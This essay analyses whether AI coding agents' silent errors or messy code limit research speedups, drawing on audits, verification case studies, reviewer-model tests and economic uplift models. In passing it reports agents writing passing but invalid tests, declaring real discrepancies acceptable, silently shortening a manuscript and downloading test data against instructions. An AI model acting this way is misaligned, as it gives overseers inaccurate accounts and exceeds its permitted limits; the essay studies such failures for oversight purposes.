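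The experts still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, and their main complaints were about research judgment. They objected to hand-picked examples, small datasets chosen for no clear reason, a lack of new ideas and writing that was hard to follow. One expert, Viet Nguyen, called it "a huge leap" to conclude from a few unsuccessful signals that no useful signal existed. Both agents had given up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests.

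The agents' code was spread across a sprawling set of folders instead of being organized into clear, reusable components, which Kirgis and colleagues say is also common in academic research. The poor organization didn't stop the agents from finishing their experiments. That fits the view that code quality matters less when code is short-lived, but the experts were grading papers, and nobody tried to extend the code afterwards.

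The study's results fit the silent-error view less well. If coding mistakes were the main obstacle, they would probably feature prominently among the reasons for rejection. Members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, so they had little motive to overstate the quality of the agents' engineering.

But the study can't show that such mistakes are rare. The team looked for misrepresentation, which is easier to find than a subtle error in a calculation. The study also covered only two projects. Even if 78% of such projects contained a serious coding error, there would be about a one in twenty chance that neither of the two did. A rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, had similar strengths and weaknesses but adds only one more case.

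An agent with poor judgment can also draw a false conclusion from working code. A company that accepted the agent's claim about signals might abandon a promising idea. This supports the silent-error view's claim that wrong results matter more than untidy code, but it counts against the assumption that wrong results come mainly from the code.

### Whether people do any better

Errors in agents' code would reduce the speedup only if agents made more of them than people do, or if their code needed more checking. Testing this requires comparing agents and people on the same tasks, and nobody seems to have published such a comparison that counts silent errors. The available studies of human work measure somewhat different things.

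*Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation* (2026) comes closest. It used an agent to recreate tables from published papers and found 20 inconsistencies between papers and their code or data, affecting 13 papers (57% of those studied). That is about twice the rate in AutoSOTA's repositories, but most of the inconsistencies did not harm the experiment itself. In nine cases, the public code or data differed from the version used for the paper, and nine more were copying or rounding errors. Only one came from a mistake in the code and one from a mistake in the data.

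One code error in about 23 papers is a human error rate of 4%, compared with the 13% to 18% of AutoSOTA repositories that had a wrong method or leakage. This difference doesn't show that people are more careful than agents. With so few papers, the 95% confidence interval for the human rate runs from under 1% to 22%. The human errors were also found by comparing a paper's numbers with the output of its code, which would have missed errors in code that reproduces the paper's numbers, like those in Shen and colleagues' eight repositories.

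There is plenty of evidence that people make mistakes in research. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI checker on 2,500 papers from leading AI venues and found an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper. People reviewed 316 of these findings and confirmed 263. The checker didn't inspect the code, however, so this isn't an error rate for code. *ReproBridge* (2026) compares papers with their code and lists 238 apparent contradictions, such as a learning rate of 0.0001 in the paper and 0.001 in the code. An agent-assisted analysis found these, and people haven't confirmed them all, so they don't give an error rate either.

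A fair comparison would give people and agents the same questions, time and computing power, then have reviewers check the code without knowing who wrote it. Whether people or agents are more reliable could well depend on the agent. If people's papers failed to match their code 15% of the time under Zhang and colleagues' criteria, Codex would be more reliable than people, and Claude Code would be less reliable than people.

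The comparison would also need newer models. The newest models tested were Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in the audits of code against papers, and Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the two-project study. None of these studies covers Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, which lead the code-quality benchmarks described earlier. Kirgis and colleagues plan more projects with newer models, but they couldn't test Anthropic's Fable 5 because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research.

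## Whether silent errors can be caught cheaply

An error does little harm if a five-minute check reveals it before anyone relies on the result, even if agents make it often. Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research describes his two software projects, on which agents did months of work because they could easily test what they had built and keep fixing it. For tasks that are this easy to test and need few new ideas, he guessed that agents' 50% time horizon in March 2026 was between a month and several years, around 20 times as long as on METR's tasks.

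He thinks it matters most that the agent can check its own work as it goes. If a company can score the finished task but the agent can't check its own progress, he thinks the task is closer to one that nobody can easily check.

Little of current AI research is easy by this standard. Greenblatt considers writing a fast version of a precisely specified experiment mostly easy, because the agent can compare it at small scale with a slow version that is known to be correct. Well-specified internal tools are in the same category, as are experiments with prompts when a good, cheap benchmark exists. Many changes to full-scale training runs are harder, because only an expensive run can show whether they work. Some of them also alter what the model learns. For example, having machines wait for each other less speeds up training but may make the model worse, so someone has to check. Setting up an experiment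 and interpreting its results often take judgment that a test suite can't supply.

A test that Anthropic repeats with every new model shows how well agents do when a task comes with correctness checks. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times. A new experiment, such as the one on near-duplicate documents, comes with no such checks.

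### What each check can find

Researchers can still check an experiment whose answer they don't know. These are the main ways to do it:

| Check | What it can reveal | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison with a slow reference implementation | Any difference in output on the inputs tried | Mistakes that both versions share, and inputs nobody tried |
| A run with a known answer | Code that reports an effect where there is none, or overlooks a real one | Mistakes that appear only with the real data or at full scale |
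| Independent reimplementation | Slips that only one of the two programmers made | A misunderstanding or design flaw that both share |
| An analysis plan fixed in advance | A switch to a more flattering measure after seeing the results | Bugs in the planned analysis |
| Review by another model | Mistakes visible in the code, including in cases nobody tested | Anything the reviewer overlooks or has no way of knowing |

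Suppose the script for the duplicates experiment loads the same dataset both times. The researcher could detect a problem within minutes by replacing one of the two datasets with text that contains no arithmetic and training a tiny model on each. If the arithmetic scores don't differ a lot, something is wrong with the script. This test would not show whether the script recognizes near-duplicates. To check that, the researcher would need to run the script on a few documents that they have copied and slightly changed.

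Unsloth tested for the averaging error by comparing results against a reference. The test would have missed the error if the texts had all been the same length, so someone has to choose inputs for which a mistake would change the result.

### Agents' errors in a game experiment

Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) used several of these checks in *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, a study that agents helped carry out. They trained a small model to play a shooting game by imitating a scripted player. The model did worse than the scripted player when the game ran in real time, and the researchers wanted to know how much of the gap came from late decisions and how much from bad ones. Claude and GPT agents proposed experiment designs, wrote the experiment and analysis scripts, monitored the runs and drafted analyses.

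Before each experiment, the team wrote down numerical criteria for judging the result and recorded a digital fingerprint of the text so that any later change would be detectable. They tested every analysis script on positive and negative controls (cases where they knew what it should report) before using it on real results. An automated check compared every number in the paper with the logged games, and the researchers reviewed each design and result.

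These checks caught two errors. First, an agent had silently shortened the manuscript in one of its drafts. Second, a statistic for how often the model chose the same action as the scripted player at first included decisions made after the ammunition had run out, when choosing to fire makes no difference. The script ran and produced a percentage, but over the wrong set of decisions, much as `f` computed accuracy over the wrong set of questions. The corrected statistic leaves out decisions with no enemy in view or no ammunition left, so in one round of data collection it covers 24,547 of 44,820 decisions.

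A run with a known answer also kept the team from using a faulty setup. To save time, they wanted to play three games at once on one computer. In five earlier runs on its own, the scripted player had hit between 86.2% and 89.2% of its shots. With three games running at once, it hit between 53.2% and 58.3%, because the game moved on without a new decision more than 80% of the time. If they had tested only the trained model in this setup, they might have blamed the model for the poor result.

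The fixed criteria helped the team avoid overstating a promising result. After retraining the model on situations from its own play, the team found in one later analysis of 29 games that its decisions were almost as good as the scripted player's. On its own, this would have supported a verdict of "strong success" as the team had defined it. But other games showed a remaining gap, and the team kept the verdict of "partial success".

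The case can't show how many errors the checks missed. Checking also took unusually little time and compute, since a game lasts at most a minute and the trained model has only about 266,000 parameters. Researchers would be less willing to repeat a ten-day training run to check for errors.

### When checking becomes most of the work

*Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues) describes eight projects in which OpenAI staff and outside scientists used agents to rewrite, speed up or maintain scientific software, mostly in biology. In seven, people focused on verification by choosing test data, setting acceptance criteria and investigating discrepancies. In the eighth, an agent sped up a program that simulates DNA sequencing, and the output had to stay identical byte for byte. The agent could check that itself, and people did almost nothing after writing the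 first prompt.

One contributor had agents combine 15 quality-control tools into a single program. The initial work took days, but getting the program's output to match that of the original tools took another month of close supervision. The agents nearly always detected the small numerical differences that remained, but tended to declare them acceptable.

The most detailed numerical case is bayesm, a package of statistical models common in marketing research. GPT-5.2 rewrote it in a faster programming language with less than five hours of engineers' time. The model could compare each new function with the original, and the rewrite agreed within the tolerances the team had set.

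Agents then added a sampler that the original package lacked. A sampler explores the plausible values of a model's parameters in steps, which should be larger for more uncertain parameters. The code should have scaled each parameter's steps by its variance, but it used one divided by the variance. Early tests still passed because the parameters in them had similar variances, just as equal text lengths had hidden the averaging error. If two parameters both have a variance of 4, the code returns 1/4 for both, and the automatic tuning of the overall step size compensates. If the variances are 81 and 1, it returns 1/81 and 1, so the sampler takes its smallest steps for the parameter that needs the largest. The bug surfaced on a model in which one parameter's plausible range was about nine times as wide as the others'.

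Comparing average parameter values did not reveal another bug in the same sampler. The team found it with simulation-based calibration, in which the researcher repeatedly draws a true value at random, simulates data from it, runs the sampler and notes where the true value ranks among the sampled ones. The ranks should be spread evenly, but for one parameter they were skewed to one side. The final version of this check took 500 to 1,000 repetitions per model, which is practical for a small statistical model but infeasible for a large language model.

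Producing similar predictions to a correct program was also weak evidence of correctness. In a separate extension, the predictions from the agents' version correlated at 0.991 with those of an existing program, but 11 of its 14 coefficients were outside the tolerance.

The checks also went wrong. In a genetics project, a faulty check raised a false alarm, and the agents responded by changing the program, which was not at fault. The developer of a data-compression library found that the agent wrote plausible tests that passed but weren't valid. The developer caught the agent's incorrect methods by reading the code. In a project to move an immunology model to another machine-learning library, two agents from different companies took turns writing and reviewing. They caught different errors, but their reviews could also lead to unnecessary code with new bugs.

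Li and colleagues collected these accounts from people who had already finished their projects, and few of the accounts include measured working times, so they don't show what share of the saved time went into checking. But OpenAI sells coding agents, so it has little reason to exaggerate how much supervision they need. Most of these projects also had an older program to compare with, which makes them easier to check than a new experiment.

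### Review by another model

Having a model review code costs far less than a month of supervision. Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed change to its codebase. The company looked back at past incidents on its chat service, claude.ai, and found that this review could have caught about a third of the underlying bugs before release. Those bugs disrupted a product and somebody noticed them, so we can't assume the same rate for silent errors in research. If the rate did carry over, the review would help only moderately. In the earlier example of a script with five silent faults, the chance that at least one of them changes the result would fall from 61% to about 45%.

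*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) also measured false alarms. A small Claude model wrote the code, and an OpenAI model reviewed it up to eight times. On ordinary programming tasks, Dong counted a program as faulty if it passed the tests that came with the task but failed a hidden set. One review caught 10.7% of the faulty programs. Eight reviews together caught 30.0%, but also flagged 16.0% of the correct programs.

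The rate is low partly because the reviewer often couldn't have known what was wanted. Reviewers from three model families all missed the same 57 of the 110 faulty programs. Two AI raters judged that in 44 of those cases the task description didn't settle what the hidden tests required. Similarly, if a researcher asks for a model's accuracy without mentioning blank answers, a reviewer has no firm ground for calling `f` wrong.

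The reviewer caught much more in scientific code but also raised more false alarms. Dong used SciCode, a benchmark that divides research problems into steps, and the reviewer saw no tests. When the instructions opened with the whole problem, eight readings flagged 87.7% of the faulty steps and 68.7% of the correct ones. The reviewer objected to some correct steps because they didn't solve the whole problem. When the instructions focused on the step, the figures fell to 72.8% and 36.0%.

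Both pairs of figures depend on SciCode's labels, which are doubtful. Other experts have found contradictory instructions in the benchmark, reference answers that they couldn't reproduce, and tolerances so tight that correct solutions fail. Some of the code labelled faulty may therefore be correct. Some of the alarms counted as false may also be justified, since a sample of 20 included real differences between the code and its instructions.

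With the instructions that focused on the step, a single reading flagged 61.7% of faulty code and 19.8% of correct code. If 15 of 100 scripts contained a silent error, about the rate of wrong methods and leakage in AutoSOTA's repositories, a single reading at those rates would flag about 9 of the 15 faulty scripts and 17 of the 85 correct ones.

| | One reading | Eight readings |
| --- | --- | --- |
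| Faulty scripts flagged, out of 15 | 9 | 11 |
| Correct scripts flagged, out of 85 | 17 | 31 |
| Share of flags that are right | 35% | 26% |

If the researcher needs half an hour to settle each flag, checking the flags from one reading takes about 13 hours, or 8 minutes per script. That is not much time to find nine errors. Seven more readings would add nearly eight hours and find about two more errors, leaving four undetected. So a quick review by another model looks worthwhile, but it falls well short of catching nearly all the errors.

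When the model that had written the scientific code also reviewed it, its detection rate for faulty code was 46.9 percentage points lower than the OpenAI model's. It may overlook the same errors when reviewing as it did when writing, or it may simply be a weaker reviewer.

Dong also tested whether a simple program could replace the reviewing model. The program checked whether the numbers in a report matched the results file and the log behind them. It flagged all 49 inconsistent reports but none of the 25 in which the report, file and log agreed on the same wrong result. The reviewing model flagged 23 of those 25, 21 of them for a sound reason. Dong created these faults on purpose, and accidental ones may be harder to spot.

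### Whether clear code and records help

A reviewer can check a result only if the evidence for it still exists and can be found. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *DiscoveryAgent*. Their research system, also called DiscoveryAgent, saves each step of its work together with the code at that point. The researchers altered 25 of 50 claims from one of the system's reports, for example by inflating a number or removing a caveat. An auditing model then had to find the altered claims.

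The auditor reached an F1 score of 0.965 with access to the saved records, but only 0.268 with the report alone. F1 combines the share of altered claims that the auditor found with the share of the claims it flagged that were actually altered, and a perfect score is 1. The auditor also did worse with the records of two other research agents, and it missed errors where the evidence was scattered. One altered claim raised the coverage of a dataset from 44.3% to 58.7%, and only three of six auditors caught it, because the summary pointed to another file for the true figure. In another case, the report left out a warning that the agent had chosen and evaluated a model on the same data. All three auditors missed this, although the evidence was still in the records.

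People showed a similar pattern. Eight researchers had an hour to look for 36 errors planted in a paper, and all of them had the code. The four who also had the saved records and an AI auditor found an average of 3.5 errors each, while the other four averaged 0.25.

This suggests how the short-lived-code view and the silent-error view could meet. Even in code that the researcher soon deletes, clarity and good records might pay for themselves through the errors they expose, a benefit that the p × n × d rule leaves out. Let q be the chance that a script contains a harmful silent error, g the increase in the chance of finding it if the code is clear, and L the time lost if nobody finds it. Cleaning then pays if

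cost of cleaning < p × n × d + q × g × L

In the earlier example, cleaning took 26 minutes and saved an expected 5, a net loss of 21 minutes. Suppose q is 15% and a missed error wastes two working days, or 960 minutes. The new term is then 144 × g minutes, so cleaning saves time overall if it raises the chance of finding the error by more than about 15 percentage points.

The results from DiscoveryAgent don't show that readable code has an effect of this size. Queen and colleagues altered claims in reports rather than lines of code, so the auditor mostly had to find the right number in the records, not recognize a faulty calculation. The four people who did badly had the same code as the others but were not allowed to use AI tools, so we can't separate the benefit of the records from that of the AI auditor. If anything, their result suggests that readable code helps little, because DiscoveryAgent's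 instructions call for modular, documented code and the four found almost nothing in an hour with it. A direct test would plant the same bug in a tidy and a messy version of one script and give each version to different reviewers.

Readability probably matters most when there is nothing to compare the output with. The contributor who combined the 15 quality-control tools did not read the new program line by line, because he could compare its results with theirs. The compression library's developer had to read the code, because the agent's tests couldn't be trusted. New experiments are usually closer to the second case, in that they have no older program whose output they should match.

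The case for keeping records is stronger, because they exposed real errors as well as planted ones. An audit of DiscoveryAgent's work on genes found that the system had sorted genes into families by the first letters of their names, which compromised that round's conclusion. In a project on proteins, an auditor found that the system had downloaded test data despite instructions not to, and identified the round in which this happened. The researchers resumed from the end of the fifth round with stricter controls, so they didn't have to start over.

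Many developers of research agents don't release enough information for others to reproduce a run. *Autonomous Research Agents* found that developers had released the code for 83% of 24 systems, but the necessary random seeds or logs for only 38%.

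## How each shortfall would change the speed of research

Untidy code mostly wastes researchers' time. A silent error does too, but it can also waste the computing power used in the experiment. To compare the two, we need an estimate of how much faster agents have made researchers, which Kwa worked out in July 2026, and a formula for how research speed depends on labor and computing power, which Greenblatt has proposed.

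### From eight times the code to researcher uplift

Kwa starts from the eightfold rise in merged code that Anthropic reported. To turn it into researcher uplift, he needs a rule for how code and everything else a researcher does combine into research output. He uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics:

output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at 50%, roughly the median of what people he asks find reasonable. He also assumes that agents help only with code, so the amount of other work stays the same. Researcher uplift is then

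8^0.5 ≈ 2.83

In the earlier example, coding became ten times as fast, but the uplift was only 1.82. That project needed a fixed amount of code, and writing more would not have helped. In Kwa's formula, more code always helps a little, so researchers write more of it when coding is faster.

How much extra code helps depends on how well it substitutes for other work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At zero, code and other work are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At one, the formula is Cobb-Douglas, and at higher values code can largely replace other work. One might expect the uplift to depend heavily on σ, but it hardly does:

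| σ | Coding uplift needed for eight times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

This is because Kwa starts from how much code people produced, not their coding speed. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less of their time coding, so coding must have become about 23 times as fast for their output of code to rise eightfold. That frees a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of their time on it, and a much smaller coding speedup explains the same eightfold rise. But each extra line is then worth more, so the overall research speedup is about the same in both cases.

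The size of the rise also happens to be convenient. If M is the rise in code output, then near σ = 1 the proportional change in uplift is approximately

β(1 − β) × [(ln M)² / 2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)

The part in square brackets is zero when M is e² (about 7.39). At M = 8 it is 0.08, so raising σ by one changes the uplift by about 2%.

If research uses code and other work in fixed proportions, faster coding can't explain an eightfold rise in code. Researchers who used to spend half their time coding could do at most twice as much other work, even if coding became instant, so they would have a use for only twice as much code.

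The coding share matters much more than σ. The same formula gives an uplift of 1.87 if researchers spent 30% of their time coding before AI, and 4.29 if they spent 70%. Kwa says a more thorough analysis should vary this share.

### When the extra code is worth less

Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because it counts lines regardless of their quality. Kwa considers several ways the new lines might be worth less than the old ones.

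Agents may speed up unimportant code the most. Kwa divides code into low-stakes and high-stakes code and assumes that the speedup for high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup for low-stakes code. If low-stakes coding becomes 27 times as fast, high-stakes coding becomes 3 times as fast. He also assumes that neither kind is a good substitute for the other. The uplift then falls to between 2.33 and 2.66, depending on whether low-stakes code used to take 90% or 30% of coding time. With an even split it is 2.49, so eight times as many lines are worth about six times as much.

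Agents may also write more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers who completed work both with and without AI added about 1.83 times as many lines when they could use it. The estimate is rough (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57) and comes from much older models. If it applied to Anthropic, the rise in code after adjusting for the extra lines would be about 4.4-fold, and the uplift would be between 1.84 and 2.08, still assuming that high-stakes code gets less help.

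Kwa doubts that longer code inflates the figure by more than a factor of about two. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, and then rose to 5.8 and 8 times in the next two quarters. His impression is that the newer models are not much wordier. His result also varies fairly little with σ at the lower figure, a 4.4-fold rise in output. If all code is alike, the uplift is then 2.22 at σ = 0.5 and 1.97 at σ = 2.

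Wordy code is harder to maintain, but here it lowers the estimated uplift without slowing anyone down. A researcher who needs a script for one afternoon gets the same help from 150 lines as from 80.

The estimate already reflects some of the time lost to messy code, because people who spend hours deciphering it merge less code. But lines that only repair earlier lines count as output. If a quarter of the merged lines were such repairs, the real rise in output would be sixfold, and the basic formula would give an uplift of 2.45. Silent errors don't lower the estimate at all, because wrong code also counts as output.

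People also use agents to write code they would not have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples of "barely useful" code at METR include code to diagram how a project's tasks depend on each other and code to redo a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. If silent errors are as important as some people think, that sanity check may have been one of the more useful things an agent did for the project.

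Kwa concludes that coding agents alone probably more than double researchers' output at Anthropic, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. Others at METR disagree. His colleague Nate Rush found a doubling plausible but thought Kwa was relying too much on one metric. Rush argued that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code output is closer to 2.5-fold. The basic formula then gives an uplift of about 1.6.

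The estimate could also be too low because Anthropic counts merged code, which leaves out most throwaway scripts. Agents may have sped up that kind of work more than any other, so Kwa's figure is better evidence about the company's lasting code than about its experiments.

### From faster researchers to faster research

Researchers who work 2.83 times as fast still share the same computers. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post about Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, Greenblatt proposes this formula:

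research speed = labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labor here is researcher uplift, and compute is the computing power available for experiments, relative to before. The exponents add to one, so doubling both inputs doubles the speed. If compute stays the same, an uplift of 2.83 gives a research speedup of 1.77, and doubling the speed takes an uplift of about 3.5.

Greenblatt is unsure about the exponents. He finds 0.7 for labor and 0.3 for compute somewhat plausible, and also the reverse. An uplift of 2.83 would make research 2.07 times as fast in the first case and 1.37 times as fast in the second. He also attributes about a third of overall AI progress to larger training runs rather than to research. Under that assumption, a research speedup of 1.77 makes overall progress about 1.5 times as fast. These figures are calculated from July data. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues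 (2026) infer from a later METR investigation that, by the autumn, AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7.

Spending data could narrow down the exponents. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that if a company gets the most research it can for its money, each input's exponent equals its share of the research budget. If an extra dollar bought more research when spent on chips than on staff, the company would move money to chips until that stopped being true. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models, which suggests an exponent near the bottom of Greenblatt's range. But the estimate covers only the cost of training particular models, not the whole research budget, and AI companies don't publish how they divide that budget.

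Greenblatt's formula itself might also be wrong. It assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between labor and computing power in AI research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated this elasticity, which measures how easily companies can replace one with the other, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. When the paper measured compute directly, the elasticity was 2.58, which means that replacement is fairly easy. When it counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the elasticity was about zero. The formula's value lies between these estimates, but they are too far apart to support any particular value.

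### Losing a fifth of the labor or a fifth of the experiments

This formula puts the two shortfalls on the same scale. Neither Kwa nor Greenblatt makes the comparison below, and its 20% losses are invented for illustration.

Suppose untidy code wastes 20% of researchers' labor but no computing power. Research then runs at

0.8^0.55 ≈ 0.88

of the speed it would otherwise have. Now suppose the code is tidy, but silent errors make 20% of experiments worthless. Those experiments used up labor and compute alike, so the speed falls to

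0.8^0.55 × 0.8^0.45 = 0.80

If the research speedup would otherwise be 1.77, untidy code alone would reduce it to 1.57, and silent errors alone would reduce it to 1.42. The 1.57 is probably too low, because Kwa's estimate already includes some of the time people lose to untidy code.

The uncertainty about the exponents affects only the loss from untidy code. If doubling both labor and compute doubles the speed of research, losing a fifth of both reduces the speed by a fifth, whatever the exponents are. Losing a fifth of the labor alone can't reduce it by more than that, because the extra compute does no harm. This holds however well labor and compute substitute for each other. If they are useful only in fixed proportions and compute is the scarce one, wasting some labor doesn't slow research at all.

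The same formula shows how much labor it would be worth spending on checks. If checking takes up a share x of researchers' labor and prevents every one of these errors, it breaks even when

(1 − x)^0.55 = 0.8

which gives x = 1 − 0.8^(1/0.55) ≈ 0.33. So researchers could spend up to a third of their labor on checking and still come out ahead. The table repeats the calculation with Greenblatt's other exponents:

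| Labor exponent | Speed left if untidy code wastes 20% of labor | Speed left if silent errors void 20% of experiments | Most labor worth spending on perfect checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 52% |
| 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 33% |
| 0.7 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 27% |

Real checks are worth less. They save computing power only if they find the error before the experiment runs, though finding it later still prevents a false conclusion. They also miss some errors. If they catch 60%, about the share that a single reading by another model caught in scientific code in Dong's test, they are worth at most 22% of labor.

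Agents can do much of the checking, but this takes compute away from experiments. By the same reasoning, perfect checks would be worth using up to 39% of a company's compute. That is plenty for reviews and small test runs, but not for repeating every experiment in full. Full repeats would leave half the compute for new work and reduce the speed of research to 0.5^0.45 ≈ 0.73, which is slower than leaving the errors uncaught.

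Human checking may be harder to expand. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck as agents produce more code.

### What would change the ranking

Nothing guarantees that the two losses are equally large. Changing the assumptions one at a time gives quite different results:

| Assumption | Research speed left |
| --- | --- |
| Untidy code wastes 2% of labor | 0.99 |
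| Untidy code wastes 20% of labor | 0.88 |
| Untidy code wastes 40% of labor | 0.76 |
| Silent errors void 20% of experiments | 0.80 |
| The same, and each error also wastes half an experiment's worth of later work | 0.70 |
| The same 20%, but half the errors leave the conclusion intact | 0.90 |
| The same 20%, but people would have voided 10% without AI | 0.89 |
| Silent errors void experiments that use 20% of labor but only 5% of compute | 0.86 |

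The ranking reverses at the break-even point for perfect checks. If untidy code wastes more than a third of all labor, it slows research more than silent errors that void a fifth of the experiments. In the earlier example of ten messy scripts, the mess took up only about 2% of the researcher's time. Losing a third of all labor is easier to imagine with shared infrastructure that hundreds of people have to change. Bad infrastructure can also waste computing power, for instance if a training program crashes overnight and leaves its machines idle.

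Silent errors waste more than the original experiment when people believe the result. A researcher who wrongly concludes that near-duplicate documents are harmless may leave them in the next five datasets. The table uses a much milder assumption, that each error wastes half an experiment's worth of later work, and research speed still falls to 0.70.

But many silent errors don't change anyone's conclusions. If half of them don't, the loss from silent errors is slightly smaller than the loss from wasting 20% of labor.

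The comparison with human work matters about as much, because the speedup is reduced only by agents' errors beyond those people would have made. If errors would have ruined 10% of experiments done by hand and they ruin 20% of those done by agents, 0.8 / 0.9 ≈ 0.89 of the speedup remains. People also write untidy code, so the same correction applies to maintenance. If human code would have wasted 10% of labor, the figure for untidy code rises from 0.88 to 0.94.

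How much a mistake wastes also depends on the size of the experiment. A mistake in a quick test on a tiny model wastes some of the researcher's time and almost no compute, while one in a large run wastes a lot of both. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments, and 10% to the final training of models it released. Errors in experiments could therefore affect most of a company's research compute, though how much they waste depends on how carefully people check the large runs.

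These points make silent errors the more serious problem if the two losses are similar in size, but they don't show that the losses are similar. The share of AutoSOTA repositories with a wrong method or leakage, 13% to 18%, would be large enough to matter, but that figure comes from one automated system, and some of those experiments may still have reached the right conclusion.

### Tasks that need very high reliability

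Silent errors can make a task not worth delegating to an agent at all, rather than only reducing the benefit of delegating it. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR points out that agents need to succeed at least 98% of the time on some tasks where reliability is critical and the result is hard to check.

Suppose a task takes a researcher five hours by hand, or half an hour if an agent does it successfully. If the agent's failures are obvious, the researcher loses half an hour on each one and then does the task by hand. Delegating therefore saves time on average if the agent succeeds more than 10% of the time.

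If the failures are silent, the researcher builds on them. Let L be the hours that an undetected failure wastes. Delegating saves 4.5 hours each time, so it pays only if

(1 − chance of success) × L < 4.5

If a failure wastes ten working days, or 80 hours, the agent has to succeed more than 94% of the time. METR's threshold of 98% corresponds to a failure that wastes 225 hours, between five and six working weeks. These figures assume that the researcher would have made no mistakes, so the real thresholds are somewhat lower. A 50% time horizon is weak evidence of whether an agent is that reliable, and it can double while the agent is still too unreliable for such tasks.

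A time horizon at very high reliability would be more useful here, but METR says it would be hard to measure. Measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, whereas METR's original study had about 170 tasks in total. Fewer than 1% of the tasks could be faulty, because if 2% were, no agent could score above 98% and every agent's 99% horizon would be zero.

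Doubling the horizon doesn't double the work that agents can take over, either. Even if an agent needs help half as often, METR expects its remaining failures to be more complicated, so each one will take a person longer to sort out. OpenAI reports that a researcher intervened at least once in over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

If companies delegate only the work they can check, the benefit may have a limit. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, the costs of two necessary processes add up. Suppose each uses half of the computing power and agents can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient would make the whole 1.8 times as efficient, and no further improvement to it could make the whole more than twice as efficient. Progress would speed up for a while and then slow down, unless agents became reliable enough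 to work on the other process too.

A time horizon can't be converted into a research speedup without more data. METR says the conversion would require measuring how long people spend prompting agents, waiting for them, checking their output and writing code themselves, for tasks of different lengths and agents with different horizons. It suggests getting this data from screen recordings or detailed logs from coding tools.

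## What measured speedups say about the two views

Companies have not yet published the kind of time logs that METR proposes, so the evidence on how much agents speed up research consists of a randomized trial and its follow-up, an analysis of agent transcripts, several surveys and a few projects with measurable results. Since November 2026 it has also included an outside assessment of how fast Anthropic's models are improving.

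If the short-lived-code view is right, researchers should get larger speedups from agents than maintainers of mature software do, because researchers don't have to bring an agent's code up to a project's standards. Their speedups should also closely track agents' ability to write working code. If the silent-error view is right, agents should increase researchers' output of code more than their output of results that hold up, and researchers should spend more of their time checking.

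### Maintainers compared with researchers

In METR's 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers worked on tasks from their own projects and were allowed to use AI on a randomly chosen subset of them. Willison quotes the result that developers took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025, which is an uplift of 1/1.19, or about 0.84.

A follow-up with newer tools found a speedup between about 1.04 and 1.2. METR (2026) considers this a likely lower bound, because the study lacked many of the developers keenest to use AI and many of the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most. METR also paid $50 an hour instead of the original $150, which may have discouraged some developers from taking part.

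METR studied people closer to AI research by analyzing 5,305 transcripts of seven of its own technical employees working with Claude Code in January 2026. It measured the time each person spent by counting the ten-minute windows in which they typed at least one message. A language model then estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work without AI. The time savings factor is that estimate divided by the time spent, so someone who typed in 12 windows, or two hours, and finished work estimated to take eight hours without AI would have a factor of 4. The seven employees' factors ranged from about 1.5 to about 13.

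METR treats these factors as soft upper bounds on uplift. In a sample of eight pull requests from one employee, 3.5 were work that the employee would not have done without AI, and this work made up about 47% of the estimated time. If that work had no value, a factor of 4 would fall to 2.1. Meetings also lower the figure, because someone who is four times as fast for half the day and no faster for the other half has an overall uplift of 2.5.

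The method also can't detect silent errors, because METR instructed the language model to count a task as successful if the user moved on to something else without complaint.

METR's staff seem to have gained more than the open-source developers, as the short-lived-code view predicts, but the figures can't establish a difference because they are upper bounds for the staff and a lower bound for the developers. An uplift of 1.4 for everyone would fit all the figures except the 2025 result, which concerns older tools. The developers also knew their projects well, so agents had less to offer them regardless of the projects' standards. And they did one task at a time, whereas the METR employee with the highest factor had more than two agents running on average. A fair comparison would repeat the trial with the same tools on people who write experiments.

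### What researchers report about themselves

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams how much they produced with its Mythos Preview model compared with what they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

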